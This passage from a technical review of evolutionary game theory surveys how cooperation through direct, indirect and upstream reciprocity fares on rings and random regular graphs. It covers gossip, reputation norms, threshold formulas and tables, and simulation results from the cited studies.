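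When only one person sees each act and nobody talks about it, people's opinions are statistically independent, and Murase and Hilbe prove that no cooperative norm is then evolutionarily stable. A donor cannot infer the observer's opinion of the recipient from her own, so she gains nothing by treating good and bad recipients differently. She should help everyone if a good reputation is valuable enough, and nobody otherwise. The result also covers norms with finer grades of reputation, but it does not rule out cooperation supported by something else, such as group structure.

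Gossip can create the missing agreement. In a model by Kawakatsu and co-authors, which Murase and Hilbe reanalyse, random pairs of players exchange opinions about a third person after each round of observation. Stern judging fails completely without gossip, but a moderate amount can make it work. With 2% errors and b/c = 2, gossip has to reduce by 27% the chance that another player thinks badly of someone you think well of, compared with independent opinions. At b/c = 5, an 11% reduction is enough.

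Murase and Hilbe suggest that small groups keep opinions aligned more easily, which may limit the size of communities that rely on reputation. Neither their model nor the gossip model restricts conversations to neighbours on a graph. On a sparse graph, news might reach the people who need it sooner, or opinions might diverge between distant regions. We need to know how much people agree before we can apply the formula.

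### Separate gossip groups

Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, model a society divided into groups. Members of a group share all their opinions, and each group judges independently. A single group is equivalent to public judgement, and a very large number of groups to private judgement. Everyone plays with everyone else, so the groups affect only what people know about one another.

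With b/c = 2 and 2% errors, splitting the population into two groups reduces cooperation under stern judging from 93% to 71%. People look good to 97% of their own group but only 47% of the other, an average of 72%. Discriminators can resist defectors only if this average is above 67%. With three equal groups, Kessinger and colleagues' equations give an average of about 65%, so defectors can invade.

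Shunning fails even sooner as the number of groups grows. The number of groups doesn't affect image scoring, for the same reason that private judgement made little difference on the ring lattice. Simple standing keeps defectors out however many groups there are, but with enough groups, unconditional helpers can invade and form a stable mixture with discriminators.

Cooperation recovers if people deal mainly with their own group, because they then mostly meet people who share their opinions. With a strong enough preference for insiders, stern judging can survive in a population of five groups. This preference is also likely to grow in the model, because a more insular mutant can always invade if dealing with outsiders is no more rewarding than dealing with insiders. Cooperation within groups therefore comes with less contact between them.

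A regular graph could have a similar effect if people who interact also hear the same gossip. The effect would depend on how the network is arranged as well as on k. On a ring lattice with k = 4, two neighbours share, on average, half of their other neighbours. On a square lattice, which also has k = 4, they share none. Neighbours on the ring lattice therefore have more chances to hear about each other from a mutual acquaintance.

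### Which rule wins

Simple standing was the most robust rule on the ring lattices, but other studies have found stern judging to be the most successful. *Stern-Judging*, by Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), simulated a set of tribes, each with its own norm and public reputations. Stern judging did best when the tribes competed.

Kessinger and colleagues let individuals switch between two gossip groups with different rules. A group that used stern judging could usually take over even if it started with less than half of the population. Its members cooperated with one another but gave little help to outsiders who did not help them in return. When individuals in the two groups judged privately instead, stern judging did poorly and simple standing beat the other three rules over a range of benefits.

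These studies therefore disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about information. Stern judging does well in competition between groups whose members agree, while simple standing does better where people form their own opinions.

*Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) studied how a larger set of norms evolve in competition, which also favours a tolerant attitude to helping. According to the Max Planck Society's *In subdivided communities cooperative norms evolve more easily*, the most successful norm treats all help as good and refusal as bad, except when the refusal disciplines a defector. Simple standing makes the same distinctions.

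### Reputations that only neighbours know

In Sasaki and colleagues' simulations, even the most distant players learned about every act. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* (Podder, Righi and Takács, 2021) restricts this information. In its model, two players drawn from the whole population meet, and each asks one of the other's neighbours about that person's reputation. The neighbour has seen the person's latest act with a certain probability and may have misjudged it. Players either follow one of the leading eight norms or always defect, and b/c is 2.

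If neighbours always saw what happened and made no mistakes, local reputations sustained about as much cooperation as public ones. Four of the norms, including simple standing and stern judging, needed more information than the other four. They failed if neighbours witnessed fewer than a quarter of acts and players could copy successful strategies from anywhere in the population, but supported almost full cooperation if neighbours witnessed more than 40%.

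These four norms are weak because if two people with bad reputations refuse to help each other, the norms approve of both. Two defectors who happen to meet therefore leave with good reputations and can exploit the next discriminators they encounter. The most robust norms in the study were Staying and a close relative called Judging, under which a person with a bad reputation can regain a good one only by helping someone good. Simple standing, the most tolerant and most robust of Sasaki and colleagues' four rules, was in the weakest group here.

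The two findings are compatible. Simple standing limits the damage from disagreements among discriminators, which were the main difficulty on the ring lattices with private judgement. Podder and colleagues started with discriminators and tested how well they withstood defectors when news was incomplete. Forgiveness is riskier there, because a defector may keep an undeserved good reputation until someone sees him refuse to help again.

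Copying only from neighbours generally made cooperation more robust, because a successful defector could influence only a few neighbours. Under the four weaker norms, cooperation began to fail when defectors made up 25% of the initial population if players could copy anyone, but not until 40% if they could copy only neighbours. The main simulations used random networks in which players had different numbers of neighbours, but the conclusions also held on random regular graphs. When players copied only neighbours, denser networks generally had less cooperation.

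In Righi and Takács (2018), *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, players use the network both to interact with neighbours and to learn about them. Under one strategy, a player copies what the partner last did to a neighbour they share. Under another, the player copies what the partner did to any of the partner's neighbours, including people the player does not know. Under a version of stern judging, the player also considers whether the shared neighbour deserved help, based on how that neighbour treated the player.

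Stern judging died out in every simulation. Righi and Takács argue that this happened because it needs to start with mutual cooperation and few mistakes, whereas their indirect reciprocators began by acting at random. In random networks of 240 players, the strategy that relied on shared neighbours usually beat the one that used information from anyone.

On a regular graph made up of groups of four, in which everyone knew the other three members and one outsider, relying on shared neighbours was still better, but by less. The strategy that used information from anyone could even take over if it was common at the start. Inside a group, two of a partner's three other neighbours are shared, so whichever one the player asks is usually somebody they already know.

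## Passing help on to third parties on rings and random regular graphs

Upstream reciprocators pass on the help they receive to whoever comes next, including defectors. The reciprocators benefit from this only if enough of the help comes back to them, which depends on the graph.

### A one-way ring

Boyd and Richerson analysed the simplest case in 1989, and Masuda restates their model in *Clustering in large networks does not promote upstream reciprocity* (2011). N players form a ring, and each can help only the next player. An upstream reciprocator helps in the first step, and then helps whenever the player behind her helped her in the previous step. After each step, the game continues with probability w.

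If everyone follows this rule, each player earns (b − c)/(1 − w), the same as a pair of tit-for-tat players. Now suppose that one player defects. The next player receives nothing, so she gives nothing in the following step, and the gap moves round the ring one place at a time. It takes N − 1 steps to reach the player behind the defector, who keeps helping him until then. The defector earns b(1 − wᴺ⁻¹)/(1 − w) in total, which is less than the others would earn without him if

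b/c > 1/wᴺ⁻¹

With two players, the threshold is 1/w, as in direct reciprocity. When w is 0.9, it is 1.23 for three players, 2.58 for ten, 7.40 for twenty and about 175 for fifty. In a large ring, punishment reaches the defector too late to deter him.

### How often help comes back

Masuda extended the model to any network. Each player passes on as much help as she received in the previous step, divided equally among her neighbours. Masuda asked whether a player would gain by defecting while everyone else cooperates. Players do not reproduce or imitate one another in this model, so the analysis shows only whether existing cooperation is stable.

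His condition can be interpreted as a random walk. Giving one unit of help costs a player c, and the help then moves from neighbour to neighbour at random. If it first returns to her on move T, where her own gift is move 1, it is worth b × wᵀ⁻¹ to her. She should therefore keep giving if the average of wᵀ⁻¹ exceeds c/b. On the one-way ring, T is always N.

In a well-mixed population, each later move brings the help back with probability 1/(N − 1), and the condition becomes

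b/c > 1 + (N − 1)(1 − w)/w

With w = 0.9, the threshold is 3.1 for 20 players and 12.1 for 101. It rises more slowly than on the one-way ring, but it has no upper limit.

A large random regular graph has almost no short loops, so help can return only through the neighbour who received it. Let g be the average of wᵀ⁻¹. The neighbour hands the help straight back with probability 1/k. Otherwise she gives it to someone else, and it has to return to her before it can return to the original giver. This gives

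g = w/k + w(k − 1)g²/k

Solving for g and requiring it to exceed c/b gives the threshold

b/c > [k + √(k² − 4(k − 1)w²)]/(2w)

| Population | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 | w = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity, well-mixed | 2 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Upstream, long two-way ring (k = 2) | 3.73 | 1.60 | 1.15 |
| Upstream, large random regular graph, k = 3 | 5.65 | 2.55 | 2.06 |
| Upstream, large random regular graph, k = 4 | 7.61 | 3.61 | 3.06 |
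| Upstream, large random regular graph, k = 10 | 19.5 | 10.2 | 9.11 |

Longer games lower the threshold much less here than they do with tit-for-tat. As w approaches 1, the threshold in a very large population falls only to k − 1, because a random walk on such a graph returns to its starting point with probability 1/(k − 1). The rest of the help almost never gets back to the player who gave it. Much of what does return comes straight back from the neighbour who received it, which amounts to direct reciprocity.

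Masuda calculated how long games have to last on several kinds of network. At b/c = 3, with an average of six neighbours each, the continuation probability needed for stability approached 1 as the population grew on every network except the ring lattice, where a random walk always returns eventually, however long the ring. Masuda considers the ring lattice unrealistic because people on opposite sides are so many steps apart.

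Masuda found that triangles, which give help a short way back to the giver, made it only slightly easier to sustain cooperation by passing help on. Among 20 players with four neighbours each, this cooperation required somewhat shorter games on ring lattices than on random regular graphs. Even on ring lattices, it required longer games than direct reciprocity did, unless the benefit was large compared with the cost.

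### Chains of help in a mixed population

In *Upstream reciprocity and the evolution of gratitude*, Nowak and Roch (2007) modelled players who start a chain of help with probability q by helping someone chosen at random. Each recipient passes help on with probability p, and the chain continues until someone stops it. A generous cooperator starts a chain every time and passes help on with probability p, while a defector never starts a chain or passes help on.

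In a large well-mixed population where half the players are generous cooperators with p = 0.8 and the rest are defectors, each act of help leads to another with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A chain contains 1/(1 − 0.4), or 1.67, acts on average, so generous cooperators give help 1.67 times each. The chains reach everyone equally often, so players of both types receive help 0.83 times. Generous cooperators earn 0.83b − 1.67c and defectors earn 0.83b. A larger benefit doesn't favor cooperators, because it raises both payoffs by the same amount.

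Upstream reciprocity can succeed only if those who pass help on receive it more often than defectors do. *Participation costs can suppress the evolution of upstream reciprocity* (Peña, Pestelacci and colleagues, 2011) adds assortment to the model, where r is again the chance of being matched with one's own type rather than at random. The more cooperative of two strategies then wins if b/c > 1/r. This condition does not contain p, so passing help on increases the difference in payoffs but does not change which strategy wins.

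The same is true when Nowak and Roch's players also practise direct reciprocity. Suppose that each recipient immediately returns the help with probability u, and otherwise passes it on with probability p. Over one turn as giver and one as receiver, a player in a population of such reciprocators gains (b − c)/(1 − u), while a lone defector gains b. Defectors therefore cannot invade if b/c > 1/u. Passing help on multiplies the number of exchanges but does not change this threshold.

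### Why chains work better on a ring

On a ring, passing help on does lower the threshold. Let generous cooperators with p = 0.8 occupy one long stretch of a two-way ring and defectors the rest. A generous cooperator gives help once to start her own chain and then 0.8 times for each time she receives it. She receives half of all the help that each neighbour gives. Solving these equations, the nth generous cooperator from the border gives help 5(1 − ½ⁿ) times. With b = 3 and c = 1, the players near the border do as follows:

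| Player | Help received | Help given | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second generous cooperator from the border | 3.44 | 3.75 | 6.56 |
| Generous cooperator at the border | 1.88 | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Defector at the border | 1.25 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Next defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chains that start among generous cooperators pass back and forth between them until a player stops or the help crosses the border. Only the nearest defector receives any of it. For imitation updating and weak selection, Nowak and Roch found that generous cooperators beat defectors if

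b/c > [8 + 2p + 8√(1 − p²)]/[3 + 4p + √(1 − p²)]

Under death-birth, birth-death and pairwise-comparison updating, the same payoffs give the other rows of this table:

| Update rule | p = 0 | p = 0.8 | p close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | 2 | 1.54 | 1.20 |
| Imitation | 4 | 2.12 | 1.43 |
| Birth-death, pairwise comparison | none | 4 | 2 |

When p is 0, players help once and pass nothing on, and the thresholds are those of unconditional helpers on a ring. Passing help on changes the thresholds most under birth-death updating. When players pass help on, a generous cooperator at the border of a cluster receives more than the defector beside her, because her other neighbour is in the cluster and gives more than she does.

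### Simulations on larger neighbourhoods

Iwagami and Masuda (2010), in *Upstream reciprocity in heterogeneous networks*, simulated 10,000 players, half of them generous cooperators with p = 0.8 and half defectors. In each round every player could start a chain. Then 200 randomly chosen players each copied the neighbour with the highest payoff if that payoff was higher than their own.

Generous cooperators survived more easily when players had fewer neighbours. On the simple ring, they survived when b/c exceeded about 2.6. With eight neighbours each, they needed a higher ratio on a ring lattice and an even higher one on a square lattice that included diagonal neighbours. On random regular graphs with eight neighbours, they died out even at b/c = 10, the highest ratio in the study. Defectors again took over almost the whole random regular graph when all strategies were present at the start,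 including players who only started chains and players who only passed them on.

Peña and colleagues repeated the simulations and estimated thresholds of 2.95 on the simple ring and 4.01 on the ring lattice. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many neighbours, the threshold was only 1.17. A hub receives help often because many paths lead to it. If a generous cooperator occupies the hub, her high payoff attracts imitators, who then send her more help. A defector at a hub turns his neighbours into defectors, who then stop helping him.

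Masuda's stability test gave the opposite result, with scale-free networks doing worse than networks where everyone has a similar number of neighbours. In this test, players consider whether they would gain by defecting, rather than copying hubs. A player with few neighbours receives little of the circulating help, so the help she gives takes longer to return, and she is the first to gain by defecting. Once one player defects, others also gain by defecting, until nobody cooperates. Unequal numbers of neighbours therefore help upstream reciprocity spread by imitation, but make it less stable when players act on their own interests.

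### What counts as taking part

Peña and colleagues argue that these chains give generous cooperators an advantage by letting them play more games. A generous cooperator inside a cluster gives and receives help many times, while most defectors do nothing. If giver and recipient each pay a fee d every time help is given, the effective benefit is b − d and the effective cost is c + d. On a ring under imitation updating, with p = 0.8 and c = 1, a fee of d = 0.5 raises the threshold for b from 2.12 to 3.68. Once d exceeds (b − c)/2, receiving help and passing it on brings a net loss, and defectors win on every network.

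Comparing players by their average payoff per interaction also removes the advantage. In this model, a defector receives b in every interaction he has, and no other player can average more than that.

The model also leaves out reactions to refusals. A chain ends when somebody declines to continue it, and being refused help never leads a player to refuse someone else. Peña and colleagues consider this a serious omission. They cite a 2009 model by Rankin and Taborsky with assortment, in which players react to refusals and upstream reciprocity is not stable against both unconditional helpers and defectors.

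### Full cooperation without competition

Utkovski, Stojkoski and colleagues (2017) reach a very different result in *Promoting cooperation by preventing exploitation*. In their model, each player asks one random neighbour for help in every round. The neighbour agrees with a probability that rises with her own total payoff so far, regardless of who is asking.

On a regular graph, everyone helps every time in the long run if b exceeds c, however many neighbours each player has. Each of a player's k neighbours asks her for help with probability 1/k, so she expects one request per round. If everyone helps with probability p, she gains (b − c)p per round on average. As her total payoff grows, she becomes more willing to help, and so do the others. The simulations started with everyone agreeing to only 5% of requests.

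The threshold is so low because everyone already uses the rule and nobody can switch to another. In Nowak and Roch's model, generous cooperators must earn enough to keep defectors from replacing them. Utkovski and colleagues instead assume that evolution has already produced the rule, and ask how much help follows from it. A defector placed among full cooperators would earn about b per round, while the cooperators would earn b − c, so defection could spread if players copied successful neighbours. The rule also responds to everything a player has gained or lost, whereas most upstream reciprocators respond only to what has just happened.

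Utkovski and colleagues then made some players permanent defectors. On a regular graph, the remaining players all help fully only if, for each of them, b/c is at least k divided by the number of cooperating neighbours. A player with eight neighbours, two of whom defect, needs a ratio of 1.33, and a player on a ring with one defecting neighbour needs 2. Regular graphs and small-world networks, which are ring lattices with a few links redirected at random, were the least robust to defectors. Scale-free networks were the most robust because they contain more players who receive few requests and can keep helping. The rule protects players from lasting losses by making them less helpful, and does not punish defectors in particular.

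### Gratitude and reputation together

Dubey and Chakraborty model competition among upstream reciprocators, defectors and discriminators on random regular graphs. An upstream reciprocator is grateful, and helps anyone, if the last person who could have helped her did so. If that person refused, she is ungrateful and helps no one. Discriminators rely on public reputations based on image scoring. The benefit of help is 1 and the cost is 0.1, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10. Each pair of neighbours meets about once per generation.

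In an infinite well-mixed population without discriminators, defectors always win. If a share h of upstream reciprocators is grateful, upstream reciprocators earn hc less than defectors on average, and only mutation keeps them from disappearing. Adding discriminators can change this, because they refuse to help defectors but help upstream reciprocators who have a good reputation. Either all three types coexist or discriminators take over, depending on how many players are grateful and how many have good reputations. For some values, the outcome also depends on the starting mixture.

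On a graph, the result also depends on what happens to gratitude and reputations between generations. Dubey and Chakraborty compared three schemes:

- With non-overlapping generations, the whole population changes at once. Each place goes to the type of its previous occupant or of a neighbour, with probabilities proportional to payoff. Everyone starts grateful and with a good reputation.
- With overlapping generations and a global reset, about 10% of players reconsider their strategies by pairwise comparison. Everyone then starts afresh as before.
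- With overlapping generations and a local reset, players update in the same way, but only newcomers start afresh. The others keep their gratitude and reputations.

In each case, upstream reciprocators were most common at a small number of neighbours. With 150 players, the peaks were:

| Scheme | Only defectors as rivals | Discriminators present too |
|---|---|---|
| Non-overlapping generations | k = 3 | k = 4 |
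| Overlapping, global reset | k = 2 | k ≈ 5 |
| Overlapping, local reset | k = 3 | k = 3 |

Dubey and Chakraborty explain the peak as a trade-off between clustering and exposure to defectors. Upstream reciprocators in a cluster keep one another grateful, while those on its edge help defectors and get nothing back. With non-overlapping generations and k = 2, a cluster is a short line with a defector at each end, and it rarely lasts because the whole population changes at once. A third neighbour lets clusters branch, so more of their members interact mostly with one another. With more than three neighbours, defectors can reach the cluster from too many sides.

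With non-overlapping generations and no discriminators, defectors made up most of the population at every k, even at the peak. Upstream reciprocators became slightly more common again on dense graphs, but hardly anyone helped there. Most of the reciprocators had become ungrateful and behaved like defectors, so selection barely favored either type over the other.

### How discriminators and resets move the peak

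Discriminators made upstream reciprocators much more common when generations did not overlap. Discriminators helped grateful players, who then stayed grateful, helped others and kept their good reputations. Links to discriminators were therefore useful, and the best number of neighbours rose from three to four. With more than four neighbours, upstream reciprocators declined because they could not recognise defectors, while discriminators became more common and then levelled off.

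Slower turnover changes the result on a ring. With overlapping generations, a line of upstream reciprocators can last long enough for its members to benefit from one another repeatedly, and only its two ends border defectors. Under the global reset, k = 2 was therefore best when defectors were the only rivals. At higher k, help almost disappeared, partly because the reset made upstream reciprocators willing to help defectors again each generation.

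When discriminators were present under the global reset, all three types usually coexisted, and upstream reciprocators peaked near k = 5 and declined only gradually at higher k. In large well-mixed populations, upstream reciprocators outnumbered discriminators. Under image scoring, discriminators get a bad reputation for refusing to help defectors, while upstream reciprocators who are grateful keep a good reputation because they help everyone.

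The local reset reversed the effect of discriminators on upstream reciprocators. Without discriminators, upstream reciprocators were more common than under either of the other schemes, and at k = 3 they outnumbered defectors. Those at the edge of a cluster turned ungrateful after meeting defectors and stayed that way, which shielded the members inside. But an ungrateful player refuses to help and gets a bad reputation, which she keeps under this scheme, so discriminators treat her like a defector. When discriminators were present, they dominated at most combinations of k and population size, and upstream reciprocators became rarer.

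Discriminators raised overall cooperation under all three schemes. Under the local reset, however, cooperation in well-mixed populations fell as the population grew, even though discriminators made up almost the whole population.

Only the comparison between the two overlapping schemes isolates the effect of resetting. The non-overlapping scheme also differs from them in its update rule and in how many players change at once, so any of these differences could explain why the peaks differ. All the simulations used b/c = 10, and the best number of neighbours might differ at a lower ratio.

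To test their explanation, Dubey and Chakraborty divided the average size of upstream clusters by the number of links between upstream reciprocators and defectors. With only these two types present, the ratio was highest at the k where upstream reciprocators were most common, under all three schemes. For populations with discriminators, they multiplied the ratio by the average size of discriminator clusters and by the number of links between the two reciprocating types. The product matched the peak at k = 4 for non-overlapping generations, but under the global reset it was highest near k = 9 instead of 5. For the local reset they used the simpler ratio again, and it matched. These measures come from the same simulations as the peaks, and their form varies from case to case, so they support the trade-off as an explanation but cannot be used to predict the best k for a new population.

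## Direct and indirect reciprocity compared as the number of neighbours changes

A sparse graph usually helps direct reciprocity more than indirect reciprocity, because people with fewer neighbours can meet each of them more often. The threshold formulas omit this effect because they treat the number of neighbours, k, as independent of the continuation probability, w, and of reputation knowledge, q, which replaces w in the formula for discriminators.

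### Sharing time among neighbours

Suppose each player divides M = 20 rounds equally among k neighbours, so that w = 1 − k/20. If k increases from 4 to 10, w falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the death-birth threshold for a single tit-for-tat player to be advantageous rises from 1.32 to 2.79.

Most of this increase depends on the games becoming shorter, since the threshold would rise only to 1.53 if w stayed at 0.8. Shortening the games from five rounds to two while keeping four neighbours would raise it to 1.97. Together, the two changes raise the threshold by more than the sum of their separate effects, because the number of neighbours matters more when games are short.

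Reputation need not suffer in the same way. The next table compares tit-for-tat players who share out 20 rounds with discriminators who know 80% of reputations, however many neighbours they have. It gives the death-birth thresholds for a single reciprocator to be advantageous:

| Neighbours, k | Rounds with each | w | Tit-for-tat | Discriminators, q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.14 |
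| 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.79 | 1.53 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 6.99 | 1.60 |

Discriminators need the lower ratio when q exceeds w, which here means when k exceeds M(1 − q). This crossover is the same for every standard of success and update rule, because each threshold falls as w or q rises.

A defector with ten tit-for-tat neighbours can exploit each of them once, which takes up ten of his 20 rounds. If everybody hears about his first refusal, he can exploit only one of them, so q is 0.95 for any number of neighbours. The threshold is then 1.07 with four neighbours and 1.12 with ten.

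### News that travels through shared neighbours

People may know much less than this if they hear only from their neighbours. Suppose a discriminator judges a neighbour by his latest act, but learns of it only if it was directed at her or at a neighbour they share. Two neighbours on a large random regular graph almost never share another neighbour, so she knows only about acts directed at her, and q is 1/k.

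On a ring lattice, many of his other neighbours are also hers. Counting them gives q = (3k − 2)/(4k), which rises with k. The next table uses the death-birth threshold for risk dominance, because triangles do not affect that threshold:

| Graph | q, k = 4 | Threshold, k = 4 | q, k = 10 | Threshold, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring lattice | 62.5% | 1.58 | 70% | 1.65 |
| Random regular graph | 25% | 2.64 | 10% | 6.59 |

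Additional neighbours hardly matter on the ring lattice because they bring more shared acquaintances. On the random graph they greatly harm a discriminator, who would do better to play tit-for-tat, remembering how each neighbour last treated her. The number of neighbours alone therefore does not determine q.

### Repeated meetings in reputation models

Models of indirect reciprocity on sparse graphs often include much direct reciprocity. In the 50-period ring-lattice simulations by Sasaki and colleagues, a donor with k neighbours met each of them 50/k times per generation. This is 25 times on a ring but only about once every eight generations on the complete graph.

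Under public judgement, a discriminator learns nothing from these repeated meetings that she would not have heard anyway. They matter more under private judgement, where repetition, as well as network structure, may partly explain the success of stern judging at low k.

Dubey and Chakraborty measure repetition by the ratio

η = 2R/(Nk)

where R is the number of encounters in a generation and N is the population size. The graph has Nk/2 pairs of neighbours, so η is the average number of encounters per pair. In the 50-period simulations, η was 100/k. It was 50 on the ring and fell to 1 only when players had 100 neighbours each.

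In their simulations on random regular graphs, Dubey and Chakraborty limited direct reciprocity by setting η, the average number of encounters per pair in a generation, to 1. Some direct reciprocity remains, because about 26% of pairs meet more than once when encounters are distributed randomly among pairs.

Fixing η also means that people with more neighbours act more often, because each person takes part in ηk encounters. With three neighbours, a defector acts as donor only 1.5 times per generation on average, and about 22% of defectors never do so. If everyone starts the generation with a good reputation, these defectors keep theirs to the end. With ten neighbours, fewer than 1% of defectors never act as donor. Discriminators did better on denser graphs in these simulations, and some of that improvement may come from people having more encounters per generation.

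When k changes, a simulation can hold constant either the number of encounters per pair or the number per person, but not both. The first choice suits relationships that do not compete for time, such as keeping up with neighbours on the same street. The second is more realistic when each new acquaintance takes time from the old ones.

### Encounters per partner and per person

*The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) combines all three kinds of reciprocity in one model, extending earlier work by Schmid and co-authors on direct and indirect reciprocity. Pairs drawn at random from a group of n people meet, and each person decides whether to help the other. Everyone else watches, and each observer mistakes help for refusal, or the reverse, with probability ε, but people make no such mistakes about their own encounters. After each encounter,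 people may update their opinion of a group member based on how that member treated them, how that member treated somebody else, or how a third party treated them.

Let w be the probability that two people who have just met will meet again. For direct reciprocity, Pal and colleagues find that full cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium if w > c/b. The condition for upstream reciprocity is the same. For reputation-based indirect reciprocity, it is

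w > c/{b + (n − 2)[(1 − 2ε)b − c]}

The difference is easier to see when the conditions are written in terms of A, the number of further encounters each person can expect. She divides these among n − 1 partners, so she expects A/(n − 1) more with each, which equals w/(1 − w). The condition for direct reciprocity is then A > (n − 1)c/(b − c), while the condition for indirect reciprocity without observation errors is A > c/(b − c), whatever the size of the group.

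Under direct reciprocity, someone who refuses to help loses only the future help of the person she refused, so each relationship has to last long enough to make helping worthwhile. Under indirect reciprocity, a refusal puts the help of the whole group at risk, and encounters with all of its members count. For b/c = 1.5, the required number of further encounters per person is:

| Partners per person | Direct or upstream | Indirect, no errors | Indirect, 10% errors |
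|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 49 | 98 | 2 | 4.9 |

Having few partners therefore helps direct reciprocity a lot and indirect reciprocity only a little. Indirect reciprocity gains only because observation errors matter less when more of the evidence is first-hand. In a group of 50 with the same ratio, indirect reciprocity fails once observers misread more than about 17% of acts, however often people meet, while direct reciprocity still works if w exceeds two thirds.

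Masuda's threshold for upstream reciprocity in a well-mixed population gives the same numbers as the second column, although in his model help flows in one direction at a time. Upstream reciprocity needs no more encounters than direct reciprocity here, but it allows less forgiveness. With b/c = 5 and w = 0.9, people using direct reciprocity can overlook up to 78% of refusals without making defection advantageous, whatever the group size. The limit under upstream reciprocity is 49% in a group of five and 7% in a group of 50.

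### Why an equilibrium may not evolve

Cooperation can last under these conditions, but a population may never reach it. Pal and colleagues simulated groups of 50 with b/c = 5 and no observation errors. Players could use only one kind of reciprocity, and new strategies were rare. At w = 0.5, every kind had a cooperative equilibrium, but only the populations using indirect reciprocity reached it. The others mostly defected. At w = 0.99, populations using direct reciprocity also mostly cooperated.

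When players could choose among all three kinds of reciprocity and mainly imitated one another, upstream reciprocity often led the population into defection, even where conditions favoured cooperation. When players explored new strategies more often, stable cooperation emerged through direct reciprocity.

Reputation is fragile in a varied population because players in this model use a form of image scoring, so discriminators who refuse defectors look bad to one another. Suppose that games are endless, nobody misreads an act, and discriminators overlook one refusal in ten. In a large population, they help one another as follows:

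| Share of discriminators, the rest being defectors | How often discriminators help one another |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 100% | 100% |

Two players who rely on direct reciprocity always help each other in every row, because neither cares how the other treats defectors. Even a few defectors therefore harm indirect reciprocity far more than direct reciprocity, and frequent exploration keeps producing them. Simple standing and stern judging would avoid much of this harm, as long as observers agreed about who the defectors were.

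### When the two kinds compete

Simulations in which direct and indirect reciprocity compete have not all had the same winner. Righi and Takács cite Roberts's 2008 comparison as evidence that tit-for-tat displaces indirect reciprocity in almost every run, because it identifies and punishes a partner's defection immediately. Phelps (2016), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups*, lists the same work among those in which both kinds can persist. He also notes that Roberts always began with every strategy equally common, which matters if the outcome depends on the starting mixture.

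Phelps therefore combined simulated payoffs with an analysis of how strategies spread from different starting points. He varied the group size and how often people met again, and found that direct reciprocity persisted alongside indirect reciprocity in groups of intermediate size. In a group of mostly tit-for-tat players, people have little reason to build a reputation, because tit-for-tat players don't reward it. The best strategy depends on what the others use as well as on how often people meet.

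Righi and Takács studied the competition between direct and indirect reciprocity on random networks, where each player had about 24 neighbours and copied the most successful one. Tit-for-tat could take over even if only a small share of players used it at the start. This was also true in larger populations, although people often expect reputation to replace direct reciprocity as societies grow.

The design favours tit-for-tat in one respect, because every pair of neighbours plays in every period. A player with 24 neighbours plays more games per period than a player with three, but meets each neighbour just as often. The simulations therefore show that a larger population does not in itself harm direct reciprocity, but they leave out the loss of repetition on which the illustration with 20 rounds depends.

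Righi and Takács let tit-for-tat players sometimes forget what a neighbour had last done and fall back on a default move. Whether the default was to help or to refuse, any forgetting made tit-for-tat lose its dominance to the strategy that judges a partner by how they treated a shared neighbour. Cooperation also fell, and runs ended either with players helping about half the time or with everyone defecting.

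The indirect reciprocators in these simulations did not forget, so the result depends on third-party information being more reliable than a player's own memory. That could be true where people gossip constantly or keep written records. Pal and colleagues assume the opposite, that people see their own encounters perfectly and misread other people's. Different kinds of reciprocity have the advantage in the two models largely because the models differ in which information contains errors.

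Closed triads, in which all three players deal with one another, helped reputation because someone who mistreats one member soon faces a refusal from another. A player who acts on information from a stranger they will never meet gains nothing by rewarding people who treated that stranger well. More links also create more triads. When players copied any neighbour who was doing better, rather than only the best, cooperation rose with the density of the network.

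Triangles promoted upstream reciprocity much less in Masuda's model, because help that enters a triangle can leave it at the next step, and each player who passes it on gives up some payoff to do so. News about a defector, by contrast, can reach several neighbours at once with little loss of payoff.

### Putting the competition on a regular graph

Of these models of competition, only Righi and Takács's includes a network. In the others, anyone in a group can meet anyone else, so the groups correspond to complete graphs with k = n − 1, and a smaller k means a smaller population. On a sparse regular graph, k can be small even when the population is large.

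A graph version of Pal and colleagues' model would have to specify who sees each act and who copies whom. If only neighbours see an act, most of a person's conduct may be invisible to those who deal with her, as on the random regular graph above. The copying rule matters because an equilibrium condition depends only on whether a player would earn more by switching, but under birth-death updating a player can also succeed by lowering the payoff of the neighbour she competes with. However, discriminators on a graph tend to live beside other discriminators, which gives them more chances to help and keep their good reputations.

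One can already estimate how much reputation would add to tit-for-tat on a graph. Sasaki and colleagues suggest combining regular networks with a strategy called Observer Tit for Tat, which refuses in the first round if the partner's last known act was a refusal and otherwise plays tit-for-tat. If players know the reputations of a share q of their partners, and only defectors look bad, a defector can exploit them in a share (1 − w)(1 − q) of rounds. The tit-for-tat thresholds then apply with w replaced by

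1 − (1 − w)(1 − q)

If q = 0.5 in the 20-round illustration, adding reputation lowers the death-birth threshold for a single reciprocator to be advantageous from 1.32 to 1.15 with four neighbours, and from 2.79 to 1.69 with ten.

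## Experiments with people on regular networks

Cooperation usually falls about as far when people play on fixed networks as when their neighbours constantly change. It can last on rings where the benefit of cooperation is high relative to the number of neighbours. Unlike the players in most network models, participants seldom copy successful neighbours.

### Rings with two, four and six neighbours

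In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) tested whether cooperation lasts when b/c exceeds k, as the rule for unconditional helpers predicts. They arranged participants on a ring and linked each to the nearest one, two or three people on either side, so k was 2, 4 or 6. In every round, a participant either did nothing or paid 10 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points, so b/c was also 2, 4 or 6. After each round, participants saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs.

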